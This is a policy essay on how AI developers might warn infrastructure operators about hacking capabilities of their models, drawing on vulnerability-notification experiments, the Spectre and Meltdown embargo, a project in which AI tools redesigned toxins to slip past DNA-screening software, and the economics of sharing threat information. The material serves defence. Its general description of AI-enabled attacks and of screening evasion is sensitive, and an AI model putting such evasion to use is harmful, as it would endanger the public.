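Researchers have run experiments on warning operators about software flaws, though not about AI capabilities. The best known followed Heartbleed, a flaw in common encryption software that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. More than two weeks after the flaw became public on 7 April 2014, a team scanned the internet and still found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They excluded devices that administrators probably could not patch, more than half of the total, and looked up email addresses for the operators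 of the rest. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025), a review of such experiments, gives the final numbers as 212,805 machines and 4,648 emails.

The team split the addresses into two groups at random and emailed one group nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts in the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% in the group still waiting. The email therefore raised the share that patched by about 13 percentage points. Once everyone had received it, both groups levelled off at around 57%.

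All 17 people who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed and had started dealing with it. When the team asked why some of their machines were still vulnerable, they usually said they didn't control those machines or had missed them. This suggests the emails worked because they listed particular machines, which a capability finding doesn't do.

A later experiment, reported in *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016), tested warnings about three kinds of problem. One was industrial control devices, much like a water utility's, that anyone could reach over the internet. The experiment included 45,770 of them. The team emailed some of the responsible network contacts directly. For others, it asked national cyber emergency teams, or the American one, US-CERT, to pass the warning on. A control group received no warning until the experiment was over.

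Two days after the warnings went out, 6.8% of contacts sent a detailed email had fixed at least one control device. The figure was 1.7% where a national team was supposed to relay the message and 1.0% where US-CERT was. After two weeks, contacts sent detailed emails were three times as likely as the control group to have fixed something. But the highest fix rate for any of the three problems was only 18%, and a second email made no difference.

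The researchers suspected that US-CERT had never forwarded the warnings. CISA has since taken over US-CERT's work, and under the 2024 proposal it would lead the response to hacking capabilities. The experiment is a good reason to test whether CISA forwards warnings before relying on it to do so, though the experiment is ten years old and doesn't show how CISA would behave today.

Chen and van der Ham-de Vos list results from many other experiments, and they vary enormously:

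| Year | Problem | How the warning arrived | Share that fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Heartbleed | Email | 57% |
| 2016 | Exposed control devices, firewall errors and servers open to abuse | Email, direct or relayed | Up to 18% |
| 2016 | Two kinds of website flaw | Mainly email | 25.8% and 12.6% |
| 2019 | Insecure services on home networks | Email from the internet provider | 75.1% |
| 2019 | The same | The provider restricted the connection | 86.6% |
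| 2021 | A privacy error on websites | Email | 33.9% |
| 2021 | The same | Letter | 76.3% |
| 2024 | Badly configured servers for connected devices | Email | 2.25% |

The studies count different things, such as machines, websites or contacts, and some owners would have fixed the problem without a warning. But the table suggests that the sender matters. Internet providers did best, and they have a relationship with their customers and a way to get their attention.

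Many emails from strangers never reach anyone. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), a study of website flaws, only 5.8% of 35,832 reports got through, but when an owner did read one, the chance of a fix was about 40%. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), a randomised study of 1,359 operators of German websites, found that letters worked better than email. It also mentions distrust as a problem in earlier studies. Paper isn't the whole explanation, though, as the 2021 experiment in the table also varied the sender and the wording.

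These results weaken the third premise without refuting it. Warnings do cause repairs that wouldn't otherwise have happened, but a developer that emails 10,000 utilities should expect most of them to do nothing. More would probably act if the warning came through someone they already deal with, such as the firm that services their controllers. None of these experiments tested a warning about a capability, and the response to one could easily be worse, because operators would have to prepare for attacks that haven't started yet.

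### When patching is impossible

Attackers move fast once a flaw is public. Researchers first saw scans for Heartbleed less than 22 hours after it was announced, and 3% of the million most popular websites were still vulnerable two months later. Models that write exploits shorten the time attackers need, and Epoch AI expects that defenders would have to patch much faster if such models became widely available.

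Attackers never use most of the flaws that become public, so an operator that can't patch everything can start with those on CISA's public list of exploited flaws. Attackers ignore so many flaws partly because writing an exploit used to take a skilled person's time, so this approach may work less well in future.

Even a short list of updates can be too much for operators of operational technology. They have to stop a pump or a turbine to install an update, and the maker may have to approve it first. The maker may also have stopped issuing updates for a controller that the plant expects to run for another ten years. A large power company can test an update on spare equipment, but a small water utility often has no spare, and a failed update may cut off the town's water.

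Some equipment has no bug to patch because its design lacks basic security. The control devices in the 2016 experiment used protocols designed for closed networks, without basic protections such as passwords or encryption, so anyone who can reach such a device can send it commands. A few of the devices used DNP3, a protocol for automating power grids, and none of the five contacts responsible for them had fixed anything after ten days. The researchers thought some of these devices might be in remote power stations and need new hardware. But five is a tiny sample, and all five contacts were internet providers, who presumably had to find the devices' owners first.

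Operators in this position can still make the equipment harder to reach. The most useful step is usually to take controllers off the public internet. If a contractor needs remote access, the utility can route it through one gateway that requires a second proof of identity, and enable access only when there is work to do. It can also separate the office network from the control network, so that opening a malicious email attachment doesn't give an intruder a path to the pumps. If a controller has a known flaw, a firewall in front of it can sometimes block the traffic an exploit would need.

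The utility should also prepare for an attack that gets through. Staff can keep offline copies of the programs that run on the controllers, and practise operating the pumps by hand. A capability finding doesn't identify which flaw an attacker will use, so both are good responses because they don't depend on knowing it. A small utility could do much of this within four months if its contractors have time, but they may be busy helping other utilities that got the same warning.

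In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter about a "narrowing window" before AI-enabled attacks put hospitals and water plants at severe risk. *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (Coker, 2026) reports that the companies told organisations to fix their most dangerous weaknesses and to upgrade or replace old systems. They also asked governments to get defensive AI tools to hospitals and water utilities, and AI companies to help operators use them. The advice is reasonable, although many of the signatories sell such tools. But they expected attacks to become far more widespread "in the coming months", and a utility that ordered new controllers that week would probably still be waiting for them when the attacks came, so it would need to disconnect the old ones in the meantime.

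## Who is told first, and what happens when warnings leak

A warning that leads a utility to disconnect its controllers could also show a criminal that those controllers are worth attacking. The fourth premise of the argument for early warning is that this help to attackers is too small to cancel the benefit to defenders. Whether this is true depends mostly on how many people receive the warning and how much detail it contains.

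### The cost of one more recipient

Each extra recipient can protect something but might also leak the warning. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, by accident or on purpose. The chance that ten recipients all keep the secret is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. For *n* recipients who each leak with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

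| Recipients | Chance of a leak if *p* is 1% | Chance of a leak if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The 1% is only an illustration, and it is probably too high for ordinary software flaws. Art Manion worked at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since the 1980s. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), he told the US Senate that he knew of only a few leaks by organisations the centre had notified, in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. But he may not have known about every leak, and most of those flaws were probably less interesting to a spy than the hacking abilities of an unreleased AI model. The risk also grows over time. If each of ten recipients had a 1% chance of leaking every month, the chance of at least one leak in six months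 would be about 45%.

Whether telling another organisation is worth the risk depends on how much harm that organisation could prevent. Suppose a developer knows in detail how to attack a common controller, and a leak would cause 500 units of harm. If each organisation told adds a 1% chance of a leak, telling one adds 5 units of expected harm. The controller's maker might prevent 300 units by sending a fix to every customer, so the developer should tell the maker. A single utility might prevent one unit by protecting its own pumps, which is too little to justify the risk of telling it.

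A vaguer message changes the result. The developer could say only that models are getting good at attacking controllers, and that operators should take theirs off the internet. If that message leaked, it might add 20 units of harm. It would almost certainly leak if sent to 1,000 utilities, but if one utility in ten acted on it and prevented one unit of harm each, they would prevent 100 units in total.

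A vague warning to many recipients is better than a detailed warning to a few when no single recipient can fix the problem for the others and the useful advice doesn't depend on the secret details. It also makes sense when attackers probably know already. In this example, the maker's fix is still worth more than the wide warning, so the developer would tell the maker first and then warn everyone else.

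### When disclosure helps security

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) tried to explain why some defenders publish their weaknesses and others hide them by contrasting open-source software with the military. Open-source programmers expect outsiders to find flaws and prompt repairs, and they doubt that they could keep the flaws secret anyway. An army, however, has little to learn from outsiders about where to lay its land mines.

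*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) describes Swire's model as "semi-mathematical" because it ranks factors as high or low without giving them numbers. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. A hacker can attack a copy of a program thousands of times at home and learn from every failure, so hiding a flaw in it may not work for long. Hiding mines may work for longer, because someone crossing a minefield gets few attempts.

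By this reasoning, a capability finding is worth keeping secret only until attackers have a comparable model, because they can then discover the capability by asking the model to try.

Disclosure also puts pressure on software makers to fix flaws. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, another source of information on software flaws. They found that disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to release a patch and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers were slower when CERT/CC wasn't handling the flaw, perhaps because the centre had better contacts with them.

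A 2016 post on the blog The Shape of Code casts some doubt on these figures. Its plot of data from the same researchers for 2001 to 2003 seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. But a simple plot can't separate the effect of publicity from other differences between flaws, so it doesn't refute the study.

Instant disclosure leaves users exposed until the patch arrives, even if it saves a month. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* therefore treats disclosure as a question of timing. In its model, a planner gives the software maker a protected period to work in private, and the length of that period affects both the speed and the quality of the patch. The usual 90-day deadline is a practical version of this protected period.

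All of this assumes somebody can write a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, questioned whether that holds for AI. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics used ideas from the same field to argue for publishing everything.

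Under their framework, how much a disclosure helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It helps most those attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on whether an effective defence exists, how many people will work on it, and what it takes to spread it.

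Software flaws are relatively easy to fix because makers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in physical locks can be much harder to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be even harder to defend against, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would do more harm than good in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

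The argument fits some kinds of AI hacking better than others. When a model attacks a hospital's office computers, it mostly exploits flaws that makers can patch, so the comparison with software is fairly good. A water utility's controllers are more like the locks. But Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly discussing the publication of research, code and trained models, which would help an attacker far more than a warning would.

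Some defenders may not need to be told at all. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and might well discover a danger themselves. A utility with six employees won't, so it learns more from a warning, even if it can do less in response.

### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

In 2017 technology companies kept two security flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, secret for about six months. The flaws were in the design of modern processors and let a program read memory it shouldn't have access to, including passwords and encryption keys. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, reported them to Intel that June. Intel (2018) told Congress that Project Zero normally allows 90 days for a fix, but extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies involved.

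The following order of notification comes from Intel's letter, a timeline that a Linux developer presented at the conference Kernel Recipes (2019), and a panel discussion reported by Edge (2018), in *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*:

| When | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel and other processor makers |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others |
| September | Red Hat, SUSE and other companies that distribute Linux |
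| October | Some developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system, in part |
| Late December | Developers of FreeBSD, another free operating system |
| 3 January 2018 | The public, including US-CERT and CERT/CC |

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, told a conference that Intel had stopped SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical from working together, so each produced a different fix (eWeek, 2018). Intel let them talk to one another only in the last week of December. It never told Oracle, and the volunteers behind Debian, a widely used version of Linux, got no notice either.

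Large cloud companies had advance notice of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, while small ones that also bought Intel's processors did not. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) quotes Intel as saying that it had planned to brief the US government but that the news broke first. According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018), none of the seven companies that answered questions from the House of Representatives had warned US-CERT or CERT/CC. The Senate put similar questions to twelve companies, and only IBM said it had contacted the government beforehand, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018).

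The Meltdown flaw became public six days early, apparently because of visible work on the fix rather than because a recipient talked. Programmers had been developing the fix in public, with a cover story about a different security problem. It slowed computers down, but Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project and usually resists such changes, accepted it. Outsiders concluded that something must be badly wrong with the processors. The leak calculation leaves out the risk that a fix many people have to build or install can itself reveal the secret.

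Even a vague warning would have been unsafe here. Kees Cook, a Google engineer on Edge's panel, said that experts would have learned nearly everything from the words "speculative execution", the name of the processor feature at fault. Naming the type of controller in a capability finding might reveal as much.

Many organisations were unprepared when the news broke. Some updates stopped computers with AMD processors from starting, and one for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion blamed the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, the lack of time to prepare. US-CERT initially said the only way to deal with Spectre was to replace the processor.

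Congress asked Intel whether it had considered the effect on sectors such as health care and energy. Intel replied that industrial control systems were probably at low risk, since most can't run unfamiliar programs. It added that telling the people who maintain such equipment wouldn't have produced fixes sooner and would have made a leak more likely.

Intel may well have been right about the risk, but operators need time to test a fix as well as to help write one. Manion advised operators of industrial control systems not to install the Spectre and Meltdown updates without significant testing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes a letter in which leaders of the two congressional committees wrote that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the danger.

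Manion suggested notifying people in three stages:

1. The makers of the flawed component.
2. The companies that build products from it.
3. In rare cases, major service providers, other critical infrastructure and the sector sharing centres.

Operators come last even in this version, which was more generous than what Intel did. The last stage also has to begin early enough to be useful. One Microsoft programme gives some governments five days' notice of flaws, which would have been a day too late for Spectre and Meltdown.

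Participants disagreed about whether the secrecy had worked. Cook thought the embargo itself was fairly successful and the failure was in choosing whom to notify. If the news had come out in July 2017, the world would have waited months for any fix. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer on the same panel, thought state spies had probably learned of the flaws at the same time as the first recipients, by watching the channels they used. He offered no evidence, and Intel told Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks. But an AI developer should expect spies to watch its channels too. If they learn of a finding that way, a long embargo mostly keeps the warning from other defenders.

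Intel did better when researchers found a related flaw called Foreshadow, telling the Linux developers in good time before publication in August 2018. The Linux project has since published a procedure for such cases, *Embargoed hardware issues*, in its kernel documentation. The procedure uses named security officers and encrypted mailing lists.

### A capability finding handled like a software flaw

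Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for anything dangerous. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software might not recognise it. They took the redesigned versions to two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whose screening missed them, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

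The two men had prepared the work as a case study for a workshop. A White House biosecurity official brought their paper to the workshop and advised them not to distribute it, according to The Tech (2025). They showed it to a few trusted contacts instead, and asked Microsoft's security staff how companies handle newly discovered software flaws. Then they formed a small response team that included makers of screening software.

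The team had to decide whom it could safely tell. It reasoned that it might as well include anyone skilled enough to repeat the experiment in a few hours. In effect, the team applied Shevlane and Dafoe's question, whether someone would have got the knowledge anyway, to its allies.

Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a patch within one or two weeks. The team then extended the test from one toxin to 72 proteins and improved the software further. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work, according to computer predictions.

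Around July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with more than 40 members in ten countries, about the problem, the patch and where to get the updated software. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium, said members were grateful and comforted that the team had kept the matter quiet until there was a remedy. Diggans was himself a participant, though, and a supplier whose software had no patch yet would have been exposed for about nine months without knowing it.

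Deciding what to publish took much longer than the fix, between a year and a half and nearly two years. Some experts wanted full openness and others wanted silence. The team withheld some details from the paper it submitted to *Science*, and the reviewers asked for them. The journal eventually accepted a compromise and published the paper in October 2025. Readers get the argument and many of the results, while a non-profit organisation called IBBIS controls access to three tiers of more sensitive material:

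- the redesigned sequences;
- the same sequences, with a record of which ones the software caught;
- the computer code.

Applicants need a reason for wanting the material and either a link to a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down, so that they can object. The second tier is more sensitive than the first because a record of what the software missed helps its makers improve it but also shows an attacker how to get past it. An AI developer would face the same problem with a list of the defences its model had beaten.

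The patches have held up reasonably well so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* describes a harder test of four patched tools. Two passed without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Diggans would like the exercise repeated every six months because the AI tools keep improving. He also told a National Academies meeting that the field needs more formal norms for deciding which information is too dangerous to share.

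This is good evidence that people can keep an AI capability finding private long enough to respond to it, but the conditions were unusually favourable. A few software makers could protect much of an industry, and an attacker who designs a toxin on a computer still has to get the DNA made. Utilities have no equivalent checkpoint, since an attacker can reach an exposed controller directly.

### Applying this to operators

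In both cases a small group learned first, someone coordinated the work, there was a fix to distribute, and the secrecy ended. The processor embargo had a set end date, but Intel was a poor coordinator because it had its own product and reputation to protect and kept apart people who could have solved the problem together. The DNA team had no fixed date and told the industry once the software was ready.

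A developer with a finding about industrial controllers could copy most of this approach. It could first tell the controllers' makers and the engineering firms that service them, since there are far fewer of these than utilities. It would also need a coordinator that knows the sector, but a coordinator that kept a central list of unfixed flaws would become a target. If there is no patch, the developer should distribute an instruction instead, such as to disconnect the controllers until further notice.

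The embargo's length is harder to copy. Six months was tolerable for Spectre and Meltdown because nobody expected attackers to acquire the same knowledge on a schedule. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind, so a six-month embargo on a capability finding could outlast the head start. The makers might have the details to themselves for the first month or two, but the general warning to operators would have to go out soon after that, even if the fix wasn't ready.

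## Free riding

A general warning goes out only if somebody decides to send it. Staff have to write it, lawyers usually want to read it, and it may embarrass the company whose name is on it. Most of the benefit goes to other organisations, which can have it without contributing anything. An extra reader adds very little burden for the sender, apart from the added risk of a leak, and takes nothing away from the other readers. A bank that never reports phishing emails is free riding when it blocks a fake login page that another bank reported.

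### A sharing centre with ten members

Suppose a sharing centre has ten members, and each has seen one attack that it could report. A member that reports its attack loses 6 units of value by doing so. The report is worth 2 units to every member, including the reporting member, which gets some help from the centre's analysts. The report is therefore worth 20 units to the group, but the reporting member ends up 4 units worse off.

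If all ten members report, each receives 20, gives up 6 and ends up with 14. A member who keeps quiet while the other nine report receives 18 and gives up nothing. A member is 4 better off keeping quiet, however many of the others report. If every member therefore keeps quiet, everyone gets 0.

Now suppose the centre sends its alerts only to members who report. If the other nine members all report, the tenth gets 14 by reporting (18 from their reports, plus 2 from its own, minus 6 for making it) and 0 by not reporting, so it reports.

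| Other members who report | Result of reporting | Result of silence if everyone gets the alerts | Result of silence if only contributors get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 14 | 18 | 0 |

Excluding free riders works only once enough members report. A member gains by reporting if at least three others already do, so a new centre with this rule needs about four committed members to get started.

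The rule also hurts organisations that have little to offer. A water utility with six employees might have to spend 30 to investigate an attack well enough to report it. Joining would leave it with a net −10, so it would stay out and miss alerts worth 18 that the others could have sent it almost for free.

Real members also differ in what they gain. A large bank might get more than 6 from its own report if other members recognise the attack and explain how to stop it. Such a bank would report even without a rule requiring it, and a centre can survive with a few such members as long as they stay.

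### Two economic models

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) argues that firms may withhold information even when sharing it costs them nothing. In its model, each of two firms chooses its security spending *x* to minimise *PL* + *x*, where *P* is the chance of a breach and *L* is the loss from one. A firm's own spending lowers *P*, and so does the other firm's, to the extent that the other firm shares what it learns. Neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach.

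In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each of two firms would spend $10 alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then needs to spend only $6.67 to be equally secure, because half of the other firm's $6.67 supplies the remaining $3.33.

If firm A stops sharing while firm B continues, B must return to spending 10. A still benefits from half of that, so it can cut its own spending to 5. Breaking the agreement saves A 1.67, and B has the same incentive to break it. If both stop, each spends 10 again. When the firms in the model are free to choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is no sharing.

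Enforced sharing always lowers both firms' total expected costs, but it doesn't always improve their security. In one numerical example from Gordon and colleagues, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. An operator that expects a developer to warn it could likewise put off its own checks, saving money but raising its chance of a breach.

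*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds customers to the model and reaches a more hopeful result. In its version, two competitors decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares can lose customers if news of its breaches leaks, but customers who know the firms are cooperating on security also trust them more and buy more.

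Under these conditions, when one firm shares or invests more, its competitor responds by doing more of both. Larger firms share more because the extra trust applies to more sales. Firms with similar products also share more because sharing eases the price competition between them, an effect that may concern antitrust lawyers.

The result depends heavily on how customers react. If one firm's sharing reduced demand for the other's products, neither would share anything. The reinforcement can also fail if a competitor's security spending draws away too many customers. The model probably suits banks and AI developers better than water utilities, whose customers usually can't switch suppliers.

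Both are theoretical models. Laube and Böhme (2017) surveyed this literature in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* and found that many theoretical works assume sharing is beneficial and that empirical validation is often missing. Gordon and colleagues had little evidence to cite in 2003. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified a sharing centre. Liu, Zafar and Au (2013) argued in *Rethinking FS-ISAC* that the membership policies of many sharing groups give members poor incentives and may encourage free riding.

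### CISA's free feed

The US government has run something close to a large trial of sharing without a duty to contribute. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that started in 2016, sends technical traces of attacks directly to participants' security systems. Participants include federal agencies, companies, state governments and sector sharing centres, and they can send traces back.

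Very few participants contributed at first. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), an audit of CISA by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that 2 of 188 participants shared anything in 2017 and 9 of 252 did in 2018. The auditors considered the lack of contributions the main obstacle to better information. Of the 17 participants they interviewed, 11 said the traces came without enough background to decide what to do about them.

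DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives figures for participation and volume through 2024:

| Year | Participants | Traces and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
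| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared items fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million items stopped. SC Media reports that the agency had security concerns. The recovery in 2024 also came mainly from one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passes on data from its customers. It supplied 89% of the items in the feed open to all participants and 83% of those in the feed for federal agencies.

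So AIS came to depend on a few large contributors, as an open centre would in the ten-member example. The fall in participation fits the theory less well, because a free rider has reason to stay and keep receiving, yet more than half of the participants left between 2020 and 2022. In the 2024 report, as quoted by The Record, the inspector general partly blamed CISA for having no outreach strategy to recruit and keep contributors. Some participants may also have decided that the traces weren't worth processing. The ten participants who gave feedback for the 2025 report did find AIS useful, but the auditors had asked 135, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

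Some of the failure to share information was due to practical problems rather than strategy. Participants told the auditors about incompatible file formats and asked for training in how to send information back. AIS had no dedicated staff during 2017 and 2018, and by 2018 its manager was spending 20% of her time on it, so a company that wanted to contribute might have struggled to get help.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024, although some of them pass the traces on to others. The total exceeds the 2024 proposal's cost estimate for a coordinator of capability reports. Such a coordinator would be just as vulnerable to losing one large contributor, since a handful of developers would send most of its reports.

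### Groups that choose their members

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit group of cybersecurity companies, requires its members to contribute. Its president told SiliconANGLE (2018) that "you have to actually give in order to receive". Members earn points for what they submit, and the minimum was 10,000 points a day when Computerworld described the system. Members earned 5 points for each trace that the Alliance hadn't seen before and 10 for each piece of context. A member could reach the minimum with 2,000 new traces and no context, or with 400 new traces with two pieces of context each. The scoring therefore rewarded members for supplying the background information that users of AIS said they lacked.

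The rule appears to produce a lot of sharing. Neil Jenkins, the Alliance's chief analytic officer, wrote in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here’s how we’re doing it* that members routinely share more than 3.5 million traces a month. AIS averaged about 1 million a month in 2020, its best year, though the two systems may count differently. Jenkins also credits attaching each contributor's name to its submissions, because members then have to stand by them.

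A points system can still miss free riders who send plenty of worthless material. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) compares a measure of quality with a simple count of volume, and treats low-quality contributions as another form of free riding. The Alliance's scoring partly addresses this by favouring new traces and context, but a new trace can still be useless.

It is also hard to know how much of the Alliance's success comes from the rule. Its members are security companies, which collect traces of attacks as part of their business, so a report probably takes them far less work than it would take a hospital. A water utility could never earn 10,000 points a day, but it can still benefit if it buys security software from a member, because members use what they receive to protect their customers. An AI developer could reach utilities the same way, by sharing threat data with the security companies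 that utilities already pay.

The largest American banks formed a smaller group while staying in FS-ISAC, which had about 7,000 members at the time. In October 2016, FS-ISAC (2016) announced the new group, the Financial Systemic Analysis & Resilience Center, which would work on cyber risks to the whole financial system. American Banker's *FS-ISAC Establishes Big Bank Group to Tackle Systemic Risk* names eight members of the center, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Wells Fargo.

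Fortune (2016) cites anonymous sources in press reports who said the banks wanted their own group because hackers were more likely to target them. American Banker's *A Glimmer of Hope for Cyberthreat Data Sharing* adds that effective sharing is difficult among so many members, and that other banks were also forming subgroups of similar institutions. None of these accounts gives free riding as the reason. Still, a small group of similar banks makes free riding less attractive, because each report is more useful to every member and everyone can see who has contributed. A community bank outside the group benefits only if the large banks pass on what they learn.

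Some sharing centres rely on a sense of obligation instead. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality centre told the panel covered by Cybersecurity Dive that large companies almost have a "duty" to help smaller teams. Denise Anderson recalled that in FS-ISAC's early days, banks shared more once they saw who else was sharing, which suggests that example matters too. FS-ISAC members gave this kind of help in 2012 when they sent staff to the community bank, which probably had little to offer in return.

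### When the sender is an AI developer

A utility that reads a developer's warnings and never sends anything back is free riding, but this does little harm. A warning takes about the same effort to write whether 100 utilities read it or 1,000, and its purpose is to reach as many as possible. A developer not writing the warning is a more serious problem than utilities free riding on it.

In the ten-member centre, the threat of exclusion works because each member wants the other nine reports. A developer isn't a peer of the operators and may want very little that a water utility has. Suppose the developer loses 6 by issuing a warning and learns nothing from it, while a report from each of nine utilities is worth 0.5 to it. If it stayed silent and the utilities shut it out, it would avoid the loss of 6 and miss reports worth 4.5. The threat works only if what the developer receives is worth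 more than 6.

In the model from Gordon and colleagues, each firm withholds information so that the other will keep spending on security and sharing the results. A developer that gets nothing from a utility doesn't have this particular reason to withhold its findings.

Developers have other reasons to warn operators. In the example, those reasons must add up to more than 1.5, on top of the 4.5 from the utilities' reports. There is little evidence on how strong they are, but each would favour a certain kind of warning.

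Developers who care about their reputation have a reason to prefer public warnings to confidential ones. A company that discloses what its AI model can do may look responsible, and in Gal-Or and Ghose's economic model that kind of trust raises sales. Few people would hear about a confidential message to the makers of industrial controllers, even though it might protect more equipment than a press release would. Disclosure can also scare customers away if they conclude that the developer's AI model is unusually dangerous.

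Developers have a commercial incentive to favour operators with money. Several sell both AI models and security tools built on them, so their warnings about AI-driven attacks also advertise AI-driven defence. A bank is a better sales prospect than a town's water department. Project Glasswing's named launch partners included a bank but no utility, though sales may not be the reason.

Developers may warn defenders voluntarily to **avoid regulation**, but they can also free ride on each other's warnings. If one company's warnings persuade Congress that no law is needed, every developer avoids regulation, including those that never warned anyone. A developer has more reason to warn defenders itself if it expects politicians to single out companies that stayed silent.

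**Avoiding blame** may be a stronger motive, because a company can't as easily leave it to others. Suppose attackers used a model to shut down a water system, and the public then learned that the developer had known for four months that the model could do this. A dated warning would help the company defend itself, though it would also prove that the company knew. But the warning protects the developer whether or not anybody could act on it, so a company that worries mainly about blame might send every operator in the country a long, cautious message that doesn't tell a utility manager what to do in the next few days.

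Of these motives, only the desire for sales gives the developer much reason to check whether the warning worked, because paying customers can complain or leave.

### Developers and each other's tests

Developers are peers, so they can free ride on each other more directly. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April 2026, its rivals learned roughly what their own next models might be able to do, without paying for the tests. Operators had also heard the general warning by then, so a rival with a similar model could easily conclude that it had nothing to add.

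A developer can rely only so far on someone else's tests. Even two versions of Mythos Preview differed greatly in hacking ability, so one company's results are a poor guide to exactly what another's model can do. Developers also have to test their own models to sell them and to decide on safeguards. They are therefore unlikely to stop testing just because a rival has published its results.

Other work is easier to leave to someone else. One developer might pay water engineers to work out which controllers are at risk, what happens if a utility disconnects them, and how to explain this to a manager in two sentences. Every other developer could then copy the advice. They could also copy a realistic mock network for testing attacks on industrial equipment, if the developer that built it published the design. The developer that funds either project bears the whole cost but gets a small part of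 the benefit, so developers will probably do too little of this work.

Public money can fill some of the gap, as it does in Britain through AISI's tests. At the median price, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 in total. Designing the network and paying people to check the results presumably cost far more. Every developer and operator can now read what AISI found.

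Exclusion could also work among developers, because they want each other's results. A body such as the Frontier Model Forum could share test results only with members that contribute their own. There are so few frontier developers that the others would soon notice one that received results without contributing any. Operators are less certain to benefit, because developers that share findings with each other may feel they have already done their duty.

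### Subsidies, mandates and data from operators

In the ten-member centre, any payment above 4 per report would make reporting worthwhile. At 5 per report, the government would spend 50 on ten reports, which would cost the members 60 to produce and be worth 200 to them. Gordon and colleagues suggest subsidies tied to how much a firm shares, along with regulation and government-subsidised insurance. But they warn that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches. Paying for every capability report would also attract useless ones.

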